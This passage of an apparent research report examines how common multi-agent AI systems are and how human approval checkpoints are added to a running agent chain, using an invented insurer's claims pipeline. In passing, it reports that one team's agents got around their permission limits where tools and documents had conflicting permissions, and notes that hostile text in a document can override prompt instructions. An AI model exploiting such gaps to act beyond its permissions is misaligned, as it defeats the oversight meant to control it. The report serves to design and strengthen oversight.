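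An even larger growth figure measures inquiries rather than use. Metavert's *Agentic AI vs Multi-Agent Systems* reports that the research company Gartner saw a 1,445% rise in inquiries about multi-agent systems between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. The software company Belitsoft then issued a press release whose headline described this as a 1,445% surge in multi-agent systems themselves. People who ask an analyst about multi-agent systems may or may not go on to build one.

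### Two figures without a known origin

The earliest traceable source for the 22% is Digital Applied's post of 19 April 2026. It puts the share of deployments that co-ordinate three or more agents at 1% in 2024, 6% in 2025 and 22% in 2026. The post credits many of its other statistics to Gartner, McKinsey and similar firms but names no source for these three. Someone may have measured them, but readers cannot check who did, how, or on which deployments.

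Other numbers in the post seem unreliable. It lists the share of pilot projects that reach production in nine industries, from 29% in government to 58% in banking and insurance, but gives the average across industries as 12%, even though an average cannot be lower than every number that goes into it. The post also puts the average number of agents at 1.9 for companies with 1,000 to 5,000 employees and 3.4 for the Fortune 500, while Salesforce's survey of organisations with at least 1,000 employees found an average of 12.

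The 22% figure has changed meaning as others repeated it. AgentScout's *Multi-Agent Orchestration at 22% Production* gives it as "22% of enterprises" in one line and as 22% of production deployments a few lines later. The difference is large. Digital Applied says that 31% of enterprises have any agent in production, so if 22% of all enterprises co-ordinated three or more agents, 71% of adopters would do so. AgentScout also reports that only 14% to 15% of enterprises reach production scale with agents, which is hard to reconcile with 22% running several together. Yet it describes the management habits of "the 22%" as if they were a known group of companies.

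The claim that multi-agent systems make up about 66% of the agentic AI market has an even weaker basis. Those who repeat it credit a market-research firm, but the original publication has not been traced. In a survey by the consultancy PwC, 66% of companies adopting agents said that the agents delivered measurable value through higher productivity. PwC discusses multi-agent models shortly after giving that number, so someone could have confused the two figures, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

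### Revenue from single-agent and multi-agent products

Most market-research estimates of revenue from "AI agents" put single-agent products ahead of multi-agent ones. *AI agents market Boom Driven by Intelligent Automation* (2026), a blog post that advertises a study by Grand View Research, gives single-agent systems 59.24% of revenue in 2025. A copy of Grand View's own summary on Longterm Wiki also puts single-agent systems first, as does Technavio's estimate for 2023.

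Estimates of the multi-agent share tend to be higher when the market is called "agentic AI". Credence Research gives multi-agent products 58% of that market in 2024, and Coherent Market Insights' *Agentic AI Market Expected to Witness Rapid Expansion Through 2033* estimates 53.5% for 2025. The name may be part of the reason. The OECD found that "agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents, so a study of that market may include more multi-agent products. But the name cannot explain everything, because KBV Research's *Agentic AI Market* gives multi-agent products only 43.21% in 2024. That is almost 15 percentage points below Credence's estimate for the same year and a market of the same name, so the two decimal places mean little. In its study of the market for "AI agents", KBV Research had given single-agent systems 61% of revenue in 2023.

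Even an accurate share of revenue would be a poor measure of how many deployments are multi-agent. A company can buy five single-agent products and connect them into a chain, or pay for a multi-agent platform and run one agent on it. A market estimate would count commercial platforms but could easily miss software that companies write for themselves, because it produces no sales. When Cushman and colleagues asked 61 companies with more than one agent how they co-ordinated their workflows, 31% relied on orchestration software they had built in-house, compared with 23% that used a commercial multi-agent platform.

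Like Databricks' growth figure, growth forecasts by segment don't show what share of the market is multi-agent. MarketsandMarkets expects the multi-agent segment to grow by 48.5% a year between 2025 and 2030. At that rate, it would be about seven times its 2025 size by 2030, but its share would depend on how fast the rest of the market grows.

### The range that can be defended

The HFS survey supports an estimate that between about a third and 54% of large companies experienced with AI have at least one multi-agent deployment. About a third reported co-ordinated agents at scale, and 54% had more than one agent in their best deployment. Nothing published supports 73%. The share among all adopters is probably below this range, because they include the beginners that HFS left out.

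If Salesforce's respondents described their agents accurately, at most about a third of agent systems are multi-agent. The share is lower if multi-agent systems typically contain more than two agents, as most of those described by developers do. Forrester's judgement points to a low share, as does a practitioner study from Berkeley, which found that few deployed agents serve other software. The 22% figure is consistent with this limit, but it isn't evidence because its source is untraced.

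A rougher calculation puts the share of all organisations with a multi-agent deployment at between 10% and 16%. It assumes that 19% to 29% of organisations have agents in production, based on figures from MIT Technology Review and IDC, and that up to 54% of these have a multi-agent deployment. The calculation combines surveys with different samples and questions. The result could be too low because IDC's 29% omits companies with agents in only one business area, or too high because the HFS companies are unusually advanced. Most of the data are from July 2025 to March 2026, and the shares may well have risen since.

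A better count would begin with a random sample of organisations, including those without agents. Each would list every agent system it has in production. Someone with access to the code would apply a single definition and record how many agents each system contains and whether they pass work to one another. Traces, where they exist, would make this faster. The results would show what share of all organisations, and of those using agents, have multi-agent systems, and what share of agent systems are multi-agent.

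Platform companies could already publish some of the data needed to measure how common multi-agent deployments are. Databricks, for example, could report how many customers ran a supervisor with at least two agents under it in a given month, and how many customers had any agent in production. These two numbers would show what share of the customers using agents on its platform run multi-agent systems.

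To show how many organisations might need to retrofit a human checkpoint, the list would also have to record whether any agent has side effects and whether a person must approve the work before the first side effect occurs.

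## Interviews and practitioner surveys: where people sit in deployed systems

Counts of multi-agent systems don't show where people approve the work, and developers' blog posts seldom mention it, but some researchers have asked the teams directly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines interviews on 20 systems with an online survey. The researchers, mainly at Berkeley but also at other universities, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, collected the data between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the 20 systems were in full production and six were pilots with real users. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and the main results use the 86 about systems in production or pilot. Every question was optional, so most percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

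### What the percentages count

Four of the results seem to show that people closely supervise deployed agents. The table compares these results with the invented insurer's chain, which pays claims without anyone's approval.

| Result | Number of answers | What counts towards it | Would the insurer's chain count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% follow predefined workflows | 20 interview cases (16 of them) | Developers set the sequence of tasks in advance | Yes |
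| 68% run at most about ten steps before a person steps in | 60 | Steps the system can take until it needs "user input" | Probably not |
| 92.5% serve human users | 67 | The direct users are employees or customers, not software | Yes, if its users are the customers |
| 74% rely on human evaluation | 31 | Any method in which people check quality | Yes, if experts test it before release |

A chain without a human checkpoint could therefore fit three of the four descriptions. The 68% is the closest to a measure of checkpoints, but Pan and colleagues asked how many steps can run "until user input is required", and that input may not be approval. A chatbot that looks up an order in three steps, answers the customer and waits for the next question would fall into the lowest group, although nobody has approved anything. The questionnaire also allowed the "user" to be another piece of software. Pan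 and colleagues separately asked whether users act as operators, approvers, observers or optimisers. The answers would have shown how many systems need someone's approval, but the paper gives no breakdown.

Prototypes and research systems tend to run for longer without input than deployed ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately restrict autonomy to make systems more reliable, and their interviewees say so too. However, the survey compares different systems and does not follow any from prototype to production, so systems that were tightly limited from the start may have been more likely to reach production. If teams do tighten the limits on a finished prototype, that would be a mild form of retrofitting, done before anybody depends on the system.

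The 74% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the paper's abstract, these teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also had a model judge the outputs. The human methods included crowdsourced ratings and red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. Both can happen weeks before the system handles a real request. The question was also in an optional second part of the survey, which probably only the more patient respondents reached.

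The monitoring company Dynatrace reports from its own survey that people verify 69% of decisions made by agentic AI. The closeness to the 68% figure is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of systems rather than decisions. Respondents would need a record of every decision and every review to know the share of decisions verified, so the 69% is probably based on guesses.

### People at the end of the work

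The interviews give more detail about where people are placed in these systems. One team automates clinicians' work to obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. Its agent looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. A second model then scores its confidence in each answer. Experts receive the answers with low scores, plus a random sample of those with high scores.

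The random sample matters because a model can be confident about a wrong answer, as it probably would be about the misread date in the burst-pipe claim. But the sample is a checkpoint only if the system holds the sampled answers until an expert has read them. Otherwise it is a review afterwards. Pan and colleagues do not say whether the answers are held.

Other teams leave the action to a person. For example, an agent that diagnoses failures in computer systems writes a report and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Six of the interviewed teams give their agents read-only access in this way. This is stricter than an approval button, because nothing happens unless a person does the work. The insurer could do the same by removing agent E and having claims handlers make the payments, but it would lose much of the automation.

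Software sometimes makes the last check on an agent's changes. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore freely. That agent moves programs to newer versions of a data-processing system, and it works in an isolated copy of the real environment until its changes pass automated tests. Pan and colleagues mention mandatory human approval at critical steps in systems that serve outside customers, but they do not say how many teams require it.

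The OECD found similar results across a wider range of organisations. It interviewed practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries, including AI developers, companies, public bodies and universities, which led to a working paper in September 2026. *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, the OECD's summary of that paper, states that none of the 25 reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many had predefined points at which an agent must wait for a person to review or approve its work, though the summary does not give a number.

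This study is especially relevant to chains because the OECD uses "agentic AI" for systems of several co-ordinated agents, whereas Pan and colleagues do not separate such systems from single agents. The OECD also found that organisations mostly deploy these systems for structured tasks whose results they can check, and where errors do limited harm or can be undone. That is sensible, but late or patchy review can be enough when tasks are reversible, so these organisations' experience is a poor guide for the insurer, which may never recover the money it has paid out.

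Only one of these studies, *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (Renney, Nethercott and colleagues, 2026), describes particular multi-agent systems in enough detail to show where the person sits in each. The study tested three prototypes in British organisations.

| Prototype | What the agents do | Where the person is |
|---|---|---|
| Security centre of a telecommunications company | Search threat reports and databases of known vulnerabilities | Asks the questions and decides what to do with the answers |
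| National register of assets | Find records in the inconsistent inventories of many sites | Asks the questions and uses the answers |
| Customer service at a utility | Sort incoming emails, look up customer records and draft replies | Refines each draft before it goes out |

The person's position in each system depends on the system's side effects. The first two systems only retrieve information, so the person who asked can ignore a bad answer. The third emails customers, and its developers put a checkpoint just before the email is sent, which corresponds to the handoff from D to E in the insurer's chain.

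Renney and colleagues conclude that all three cases reaffirm the need for human involvement. But they did not run any of the prototypes without a person, so the cases show what the developers chose, not what would have happened without human involvement. Most of the authors work for the consultancy that developed the approach, and the trials were small. Three people rated the customer-service system on 24 real emails. Their average safety ratings ranged from 3.3 to 5.0 out of 5, so even a well-placed checkpoint would have given different results depending on who was reviewing.

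The reported savings also seem to leave out the cost of the checkpoint. The system drafts about five emails a minute at roughly £0.05 each. The utility estimates that staff had produced three a minute at £0.33 each, or about £1 of labour a minute. At that rate, £0.05 pays for three seconds of a reviewer's time, so it almost certainly covers only the draft. An organisation that used this figure to budget for a checkpoint would badly underestimate the cost.

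In many of these systems, the reviewer's role comes from an older process. The utility's staff answered the emails and engineers fixed the failures before the systems were introduced. Pan and colleagues observe that teams adapt existing business processes instead of building fully autonomous workers. Keeping an employee who knows the work is easier than finding one later. If the insurer automated its claims department two years ago, the handlers who could have judged the burst-pipe claim may have left.

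Most of the services in the study would still work if they had to wait for a person. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 have systems that can work in the background, and seven of these already involve human review without tight deadlines. In the survey, 66% of 53 respondents could accept response times of minutes or longer. Voice agents are one exception, because callers notice a pause of a few seconds. But a limit of minutes is short for a human checkpoint, since the reviewer may be in a meeting or asleep.

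### Prompts fitted to one model, and older systems

Two of Pan and colleagues' findings bear on adding oversight to a running system, though they did not ask about it. The first is that prompts, tests and the software around an agent become fitted to one model's behaviour. A newer model can break a working workflow, even if it is more capable, so one team that builds software-development agents has to keep old models running alongside new ones.

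No one in the study measured the effect of adding a human checkpoint, which is a different kind of change from a new model. Still, if the insurer changed D's prompt to make the agent explain each decision to a reviewer, it would be altering text that its engineers had tuned by trial and error, and they would have to repeat their tests. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no formal benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known correct outputs) to test against and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparisons between versions.

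Prompts are also the study's closest evidence of controls that teams added late. About half of 33 deployed systems had prompts under 500 tokens, but 12% had prompts over 10,000. The interviews suggest that long prompts often grow over time, as teams add safeguards, exceptions and company policies. Teams may do this because adding a rule is quick and doesn't require changing the rest of the software. But the model may not follow the rule, and each addition makes it harder for engineers to predict how the next one will interact with the others.

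The second finding is that connecting agents to older systems, with their security and compliance requirements, limited what the agents could do or where the team could deploy them in five of the 20 cases. These cases involved personnel work, automated communications, software development, cloud services and the diagnosis of computer failures. In the diagnosis case, the team built a layer of simplified tools between the agent and the company's production systems, so that the agent never touches them directly. Such a layer would be a convenient place to add a checkpoint later, because every action has to pass through it.

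The cloud-services team gave its agents the same permissions as the employees they assist, but reported that agents could get around these limits where tools and documents had conflicting permissions. An insurer that put a checkpoint on one route to its payment system could have the same problem if an older route remained open.

Of the 20 teams, 17 had written their own agent software and three used an outside framework. In the survey, 61% of 29 respondents used an outside framework. Teams with their own code can put a pause wherever they like, but they have to build it themselves.

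### Approval of changes to production

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, which asked whether organisations let changes go live after automated tests, with no human review. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that allow this or plan to do so fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

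Fewer organisations do it than either figure suggests. In August, 32% already allowed it, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards it within a year. A further 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, compared with 20% in July.

The comparison between the two months is doubtful because each wave had its own self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. People with the final say over AI purchases made up more of the August group (53%, against 44% in July), but this difference cannot explain the fall. In July they were more willing than average to do without human review (88%, against 75% overall), so having more of them should have raised the August figure. The share willing to do so also fell within this group, to 61% in August.

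Other answers suggest that the groups differed in ways nobody recorded. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in one month, very fast for large organisations. Plumb treats this as growing adoption, but surveying a different set of companies would produce the same result. The previous month had brought a swing in the other direction. In VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of organisations that fully trusted automated evaluation nearly tripled between June and July.

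VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) describes the June wave, which covered 157 enterprises. Two-thirds of them allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. If all three waves used the same base, the share went from about 67% in June to 75% in July and 56% in August. Plumb calls the rise from 20% to 42% statistically significant, but a significance test cannot correct for different kinds of people volunteering each month. She also warns that the results may not hold for the whole market. The August respondents were more cautious than the July ones, but the data do not show that any company became more cautious.

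Even a reliable trend would be weak evidence about checkpoints inside a chain, because the survey, like Microsoft's rule on releases, covers changes to software, not the individual cases that agents handle. The 42% also expect to keep a review they presumably already have, which is easier than adding one. Asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, about 30% of respondents chose human review in both months, so the greater caution in August did not come with more interest in paying for reviewers.

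### Teams without human review

Nearly all the teams in these studies had planned for human review, or had limited their agents to harmless actions, before release. That may be partly why their systems succeeded, but the result also depends on how researchers found the teams. Pan and colleagues began with their own professional contacts and recruited more teams at events for agent developers. They chose systems that had reached users, and companies decided whether their staff could take part. A company whose agents make payments unsupervised has little reason to volunteer. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as estimates of how common a practice is.

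The interviewers asked why each team had its balance of automation and human involvement, and whether it was "by design or limitation". Their published outline has no question about when the team added the human step or what it had to change to do so. In the survey, only one of 29 respondents ranked transparency and governance as the greatest challenge, while 11 chose core technical performance. Oversight may have been easy for these teams, or they may have settled it before they had users whom a change would disrupt.

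A survey by OneTrust, which sells software for governing AI, found that 47% of respondents' organisations encourage the use of agents with defined oversight and controls in place. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports that another 40% encourage it while their controls are still in development. OneTrust benefits if companies worry about overseeing agents, and "controls" can include much besides human approval. But the 40% are the most likely to end up adding a checkpoint to a system that is already running, and neither the Berkeley team nor the OECD set out to find such organisations.

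## Engineering analysis: what it takes to add a pause to a running chain

The interview studies did not include questions about how teams add a checkpoint to a running chain, but the companies that sell software for building agents have documented how a pause works. Their manuals are reliable on what the software does when it stops and resumes, and on mistakes to avoid. They contain no figures on how long adding a pause to an existing system takes or how often it goes wrong.

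The insurer's engineers are considering two places for a checkpoint. They could hold each claim after D, before E pays it. Or they could hold it between B and C, before the later agents prepare an estimate and a letter that rely on B's finding that the policy covers the damage.

### Saved state that survives a restart

An engineer might hold claims before E by adding a line to the orchestrator that sends D's draft to a claims handler and waits for an answer. This would work in a demonstration, but the program would keep the waiting claims in its working memory, so a restart in production would erase them.

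The chain takes in about 83 claims an hour, so if handlers take four hours on average to answer, about 333 claims are waiting at any moment. If handlers go home at five on Friday and return at nine on Monday, about 5,300 claims build up over the weekend. An engineer who installed an update on Sunday night would lose every claim waiting at that point.

The waiting claims therefore have to be stored in a database. LangGraph, LangChain's software for building agents, arranges a chain as a graph of steps called nodes. According to LangChain, when a node calls the pause function, LangGraph saves the graph's state and waits indefinitely. It saves the state under an identifier, and whoever resumes the claim must supply the same identifier, because a new one starts an empty run. The insurer would also need a record linking each claim number to its identifier. CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*,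 a guide to an open-source agent framework, recommends shared storage so that a different machine can resume the work.

Durable workflow engines, which record each step so that a long process can survive a crash, offer the same protection. According to Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, a process on the company's engine uses no computing power while it waits for a person, because its state sits on a server until an answer arrives. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes waits of months or longer on that company's platform. The main effort is in moving a chain onto such an engine if its developers wrote it as an ordinary program.

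The insurer could avoid the move at this point in the chain, because E needs only D's finished draft. D could write the draft to a database table with the status "awaiting approval", and a small separate program could start E when a handler approves it. The table row would then be the saved state. Pausing in the middle of an agent's loop is harder, because the software must also store the model's context and its pending tool call.

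### How a restarted step can pay twice

When the handler answers, LangGraph does not continue from the line where it stopped. It runs the whole node again from the beginning, and this time the pause function returns the handler's answer. Any code before the pause runs a second time. Suppose the engineers want a handler to read E's letter, so they put the pause just before the letter goes out:

```
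step E(claim):
    pay(claim.customer, claim.amount)
    answer = ask_a_person("Send this letter?", claim.letter)
    if answer is "approve":
        send(claim.letter)
```

On the first run, the step pays the customer £900, then stops for the handler to approve the letter. When the handler approves it two hours later, the step starts again from its first line and pays the customer another £900.

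The engineers can prevent this by moving the payment below the question, which is also where the insurer wants it:

```
step E(claim):
    answer = ask_a_person("Pay this claim?", claim)
    if answer is "approve":
        pay(claim.customer, claim.amount)
        send(claim.letter)
```

This version can still pay twice. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a program that completes its work but crashes just before it reports success. The engine has no record that the step finished, so it runs the step again. If the engine has stored the handler's approval, the second payment goes out without a new approval request.

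A unique request key, which engineers call an idempotency key, prevents the duplicate:

```
in step E:
    pay(claim.customer, claim.amount,
        key = claim.number + "-payment-1")

in the payment service, for each request:
    if it already has a record of this key:
        return the earlier result
    otherwise:
        record the key, pay, and store the result
```

The key must stay the same at every attempt. If the step generated a random key each time it ran, the service would treat a retry as a new payment. Temporal suggests combining the identifiers of the workflow run and the step, which do not change when the engine retries. Using the claim number also prevents a duplicate payment if an engineer restarts the whole claim from A, because the run gets a new identifier but the claim keeps its number. The ending "payment-1" allows a legitimate second payment on the same claim.

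The service that receives the request has to enforce the key. Many payment companies do this. If E pays through an old accounting system that ignores keys, the insurer must either change that system or put a program in front of it to keep the list.

Keys also expire. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the payment company keeps them for at least 24 hours in the older version of its interface, and a request that reuses a key after its removal can trigger a new payment. In the faulty version of step E, a key would therefore protect a claim that a handler approves the same afternoon, but perhaps not one that waits from Friday to Monday. In the corrected version, the wait does no harm because the insurer doesn't send the key until the claim is approved. The engineers should fix the order of the lines before they add the key.

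Retrying a payment is harder if a handler can edit the amount. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe returns an error when a request reuses a key with different details. Suppose an attempt to pay £900 broke off without a result, and a handler then cuts the amount to £700. Reusing the old key would return an error, but with a new key the insurer could end up paying both amounts. Someone has to find out what happened to the £900 payment before the insurer sends anything else.

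Developers can also tell some engines not to repeat a step. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends an "at most once" setting for operations such as charging a card, but the setting applies to each retry separately, so a developer who wants only one attempt must also turn off retries. A crash before the charge goes through can then leave the customer uncharged until somebody notices. With a request key, the engine can safely try again.

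### Code that nobody wrote with a pause in mind

A developer who builds a new chain can put each side effect in its own step from the start, but in a retrofit the steps already exist. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, a team reports that some of its nodes, before pausing, do work that should happen only once. To guarantee that the work isn't repeated, the team would have to split each of those nodes in two, which it calls "ceremony forced by the runtime". LangChain recommends this kind of separation where possible. The post is one team's complaint and doesn't show how common the problem is, but the insurer would have it in any step that mixes a side effect with a question.

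Existing error handling can also block the pause, and this is harder to notice. LangGraph pauses a node by raising a special kind of error, which the surrounding software treats as a signal to stop. Production code often catches every error so that one bad claim does not stop the rest. Such code would catch this signal too, and the chain would not pause. Depending on what the code does after an error, E could then pay without an answer. LangChain warns developers about this, but the engineers would have to check old code for it line by line.

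Updates also cause trouble because a claim may pause under one version of the chain and resume under another. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software kit, recommends storing a version number with the saved state and, for long waits, keeping two versions of the kit installed. LangGraph matches answers to questions by order within a node. If an update inserted a new question before the existing one, LangGraph could apply a handler's "approve" to a question she had never seen. The insurer could avoid this by letting waiting claims finish on the old version, much as Anthropic does with research under way when it releases an update.

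### Callers, deadlines and expired data

Another program starts the chain and expects a result. For example, the insurer's website might show the customer within three minutes whether the insurer has paid. OpenAI's *Results and state* says that when a run pauses for approval, the caller receives the saved state and a list of pending decisions, and the final answer may be empty. A website that treats an empty answer as a failure may submit the claim again, and two handlers may then review the same claim. The request key would prevent a second payment but not the duplicate review.

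Restate, which also makes software for durable processes, illustrates human approval with an insurance claim that the caller starts without waiting for the result. The insurer would have to change its website to work this way and show "under review", and update every report or program that assumes a claim finishes in minutes. Other departments may own some of those programs, and the engineers may not know about all of them.

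The chain also has to match each decision to the right approval request. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, each request has an identifier, and the workflow accepts a decision only if it includes the pending request's identifier. Otherwise a late click on an old draft could approve a new one. If the handlers already approve payments in a separate claims system, LangChain advises developers to look up the decision there when the chain resumes, and to treat the resume signal only as a sign that the person has come back.

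A pause also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. LangGraph waits indefinitely unless developers add a deadline. Temporal's sample cancels the action after five minutes. Cloudflare's sample sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24 hours, and stops waiting after seven days. These are demonstration values, and the right choice depends on the work. If the insurer paid every claim that ran out of time, staff would have a chance to intervene, but payment would no longer require their approval. If it rejected those claims, customers with valid ones would lose money because nobody reviewed them in time. Holding the claim and passing it to another handler is safer, as long as somebody watches the length of the queue.

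A claim can also go out of date while it waits. LangChain advises developers to read outside data again after a long pause, before any side effect. The customer may have changed bank accounts, or another department may have paid part of the claim. The handler approved a particular amount to a particular account, so if either has changed, the chain should get her approval again. To detect a change, it has to store exactly what she approved and compare that with the payment it is about to make.

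Credentials also expire, so a pass to the payment system that E obtained on Friday may no longer work on Monday. The insurer could store a longer-lasting password with the claim, but then anyone who can read the saved state can read the password. OpenAI warns against keeping secrets in the saved state and lets the resuming program supply fresh context. E should obtain its credentials after the approval.

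### A checkpoint between B and C

A handler who sees the claim after B could correct the date before C and D do any work on it. The pause would still need saved state, callers that can wait, and a rule for what happens if the handler doesn't respond. A repeated payment is less of a danger this early, because only E has side effects. But if the engineers put the pause inside B's step, the step restarts after the approval, and because a model may give a different answer each time it runs, B may reach a different finding from the one the handler approved. C would then work from a finding that nobody had reviewed. The pause therefore needs its own step, after the chain has saved B's output.

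The pause also needs a moment when B has finished and C has not started, which doesn't exist if the insurer runs the two at the same time to save a minute. The engineers could go back to running them one after the other, which makes every claim slower. Or they could let C go ahead and hold both results before D, which wastes C's work whenever the handler rejects B's finding. That does no harm if C only estimates an amount, but if C also books a surveyor, the surveyor may already be on the way to a house that the policy doesn't cover.

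If both branches can ask a person something, the chain needs a rule for partial answers. The frameworks handle this differently:

- LangGraph attaches each answer to the identifier of its question when several branches pause together.
- OpenAI's kit lets the approved calls continue and pauses the run again for the rest.
- In Eino, a coordinating agent combines its subagents' pauses into one. When a person answers only some of them, each of the other paused agents must pause again to preserve its state. Developers of custom agents have to write this themselves, so agents from before the retrofit may not do it.

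If one handler decides that the policy does not cover the damage while another is still considering C's estimate, the system needs a rule for whether to withdraw the second question. The insurer has to set that rule in advance, because no framework can supply it.

Rejection is also more complicated here. Before E, a rejected claim can leave the chain and go to a handler, but between B and C the insurer will probably want a corrected claim to continue. When the handler changes 8 March to 3 March, B's finding no longer holds and B has to run again with the new date. The chain needs a way to send the claim back to B, and if C has already produced an estimate from the old finding, the code must discard it.

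The later agents may not handle a person's corrections well. The insurer's engineers tuned C's prompt on output from B, so if a handler types "actually the 3rd, see form" into the finding, C receives a kind of text that nobody tested it on. LangGraph lets developers define the fields for a reviewer's answer, such as a yes or no, a note and a number. With some kinds of definition it rejects an answer of the wrong type, but with others it only displays the fields and accepts anything. A form that produces the same fields as B would prevent most unfamiliar input from reaching C. Evidence meant for the handler should also be sent separately from B's output, because otherwise C would receive the evidence too.

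### What the handler would see

In OpenAI's sample program, the person sees the agent's name, the tool it wants to use and the details of the call, and answers yes or no. Cloudflare advises developers to show exactly what an action will do. This helps the person catch a payment to the wrong account, but on the burst-pipe claim the call contains only an amount and a bank account, not the date. A handler between B and C would see the date, but not the handwritten form.

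If the insurer wants handlers to see the form, A has to save a link to it, and the link has to reach the checkpoint unchanged. Ordinary code should pass the link along, because a model that rewrites its input may drop or alter it.

The handler may also want to know how B reached its finding, but the agents' records may be hard to match. Suppose A's log uses document numbers, B's uses policy numbers and C's uses estimate numbers. If a customer has two claims under one policy, nobody can tell which of B's entries belongs to which claim. The engineers would have to give every claim one identifier at the start and make all five agents record it. The change to each agent is small, but claims processed earlier would still lack the identifier. *Agent-Native Applications* proposes a shared layer, an "agent mesh", which handles the agents' interactions and records them for audit. This could replace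 five changes with one, but the insurer would first have to route its existing agents through the layer, and so far only selected parts of the design have been prototyped.

If a repair firm's agent replaced C, the handler could not see how it reached its estimate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that the protocols connecting such agents do not make the delegation trustworthy. Even within one company, two agents may pause in incompatible ways. AG-UI is a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, and a draft addition to it, the *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle Proposal*, was written because there was no standard for handling pauses across frameworks. An insurer that built B in LangGraph and C in OpenAI's kit may have to write its own code to translate between the two.

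### Every route to the payment

A checkpoint protects the insurer only if every path to a payment passes through it. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named this principle complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorised. The rule also applies during startup, failure recovery and maintenance, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were concerned with unauthorised users, but a payment made by mistake can bypass the checkpoint just as easily if any path is left unchecked.

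Suppose the insurer has a nightly program that pays any claim with a decision but no payment, because the bank's connection sometimes fails. Nobody thinks of this program as part of the chain. After the retrofit, claims waiting for a handler also have a decision but no payment, so the program pays them all on the first night, before the handlers have reviewed them. Support staff may also have a script for urgent cases that bypasses the checkpoint.

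Shared credentials make such routes hard to find and close. If all five agents and the nightly program log in to the payment system with the same account, the system cannot distinguish E's approved request from any other. It would accept a payment from B, which has no reason to make one. To enforce the checkpoint, the engineers have to restrict the right to pay to the program that checks for approval. Some forgotten program will probably stop working when they do, which is inconvenient but reveals the route. AWS describes a similar arrangement for the approvals themselves, in which the approval application holds the credentials and reviewers work only through it.

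Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. OpenAI's kit lets a person approve a tool for the rest of a run, and the saved state preserves that choice through later pauses. One click therefore covers a single claim if each claim is a separate run, but it approves up to 200 payments if the insurer processes claims in batches of 200 and treats each batch as a run.

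The principle was proposed as a warning sign and can have exceptions. An insurer may keep an emergency payment route for a family without heating in January. The insurer should know that the route exists, limit who can use it and review every payment made through it.

### The case for a gateway

An engineer could reasonably object that most of this work is unnecessary. The insurer wants to stop wrong payments, and only E can pay. A gateway, a program that all the agents' tool calls must pass through, could intercept the payment request without any change to the agents. A to D would keep their prompts, formats and speed, and would not need retesting.

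AWS, which sells such a gateway, argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that the control belongs where software carries out the model's tool calls, because hostile text in a document can override instructions in a prompt. Checks inside each tool are more dependable than prompt instructions, but an organisation with hundreds of tools will struggle to keep track of the checks. Once a customer attaches a policy, AWS's gateway blocks every call by default, and the customer writes rules for what to allow. The same request always gets the same decision, and AWS's software can test the rules for contradictions before they take effect.

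The gateway also suits the way companies divide responsibility. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that security and compliance teams could set such rules without changing agent code. According to AWS, enforcement does not depend on how developers built the agent. That would help if the people who wrote the chain had left the insurer, or if the insurer had bought some of the agents from a supplier.

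A hook, which is code that the harness runs before each tool call, can do much the same on a smaller scale. HKU SPACE's *Human-in-the-loop constructs for agentic workflows in healthcare and life sciences*, a repost of an AWS article, describes a hook that intercepts tool calls and an alternative that puts the approval logic inside the tool. With OpenAI's kit, a developer marks the payment tool as requiring approval, which can take one line of code. The rule applies to every agent in the run that calls the tool, including agents started by other agents. Cloudflare's version for agents that write their own code also deals with repeated side effects. It logs completed calls, and after an approval it reruns the code but takes the earlier results from the log.

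This case is largely right for the payment. The insurer can reliably stop a payment at the last moment when stopping it still helps, and it has to change only one place instead of five. The same rule also covers any agent the insurer adds later, provided the new agent has no other way to pay.

A checkpoint has to do more than stop a call, however. AWS describes its policies as allowing or denying a call, and neither holds a claim until a person can review it. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows what else is needed, using the example of an agent that processes food assistance in the United States. One rule permits the agent to approve a routine renewal if the household's income has not changed and the confidence score is at least 0.92. Another forbids approval if income has changed, so a caseworker has to decide. AWS uses a separate workflow product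 to make the process wait for the caseworker and then continue. Customers have to write their own code for more flexible escalation, such as sending a denial to a supervisor if the household has young children. The insurer would still need saved state, request keys, callers that can wait, and a rule for when nobody responds. A gateway also controls only the calls that go through it, so the nightly program would remain a problem.

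A rule at the gateway also depends on the data it receives. AWS distinguishes between details in a signed login, which a model cannot alter, and details the model supplies in its call. A supplied the incident date on the burst-pipe claim, so a rule that refuses payment for damage before the policy began would let the claim through.

The handler would then receive a request with an amount, an account and D's clear letter. But if the request includes the claim number and the insurer stores its forms under that number, the gateway's approval screen can link to the original form. Adding the link takes far less work than redesigning the handoffs, and it would give the handler a chance to notice the 3.

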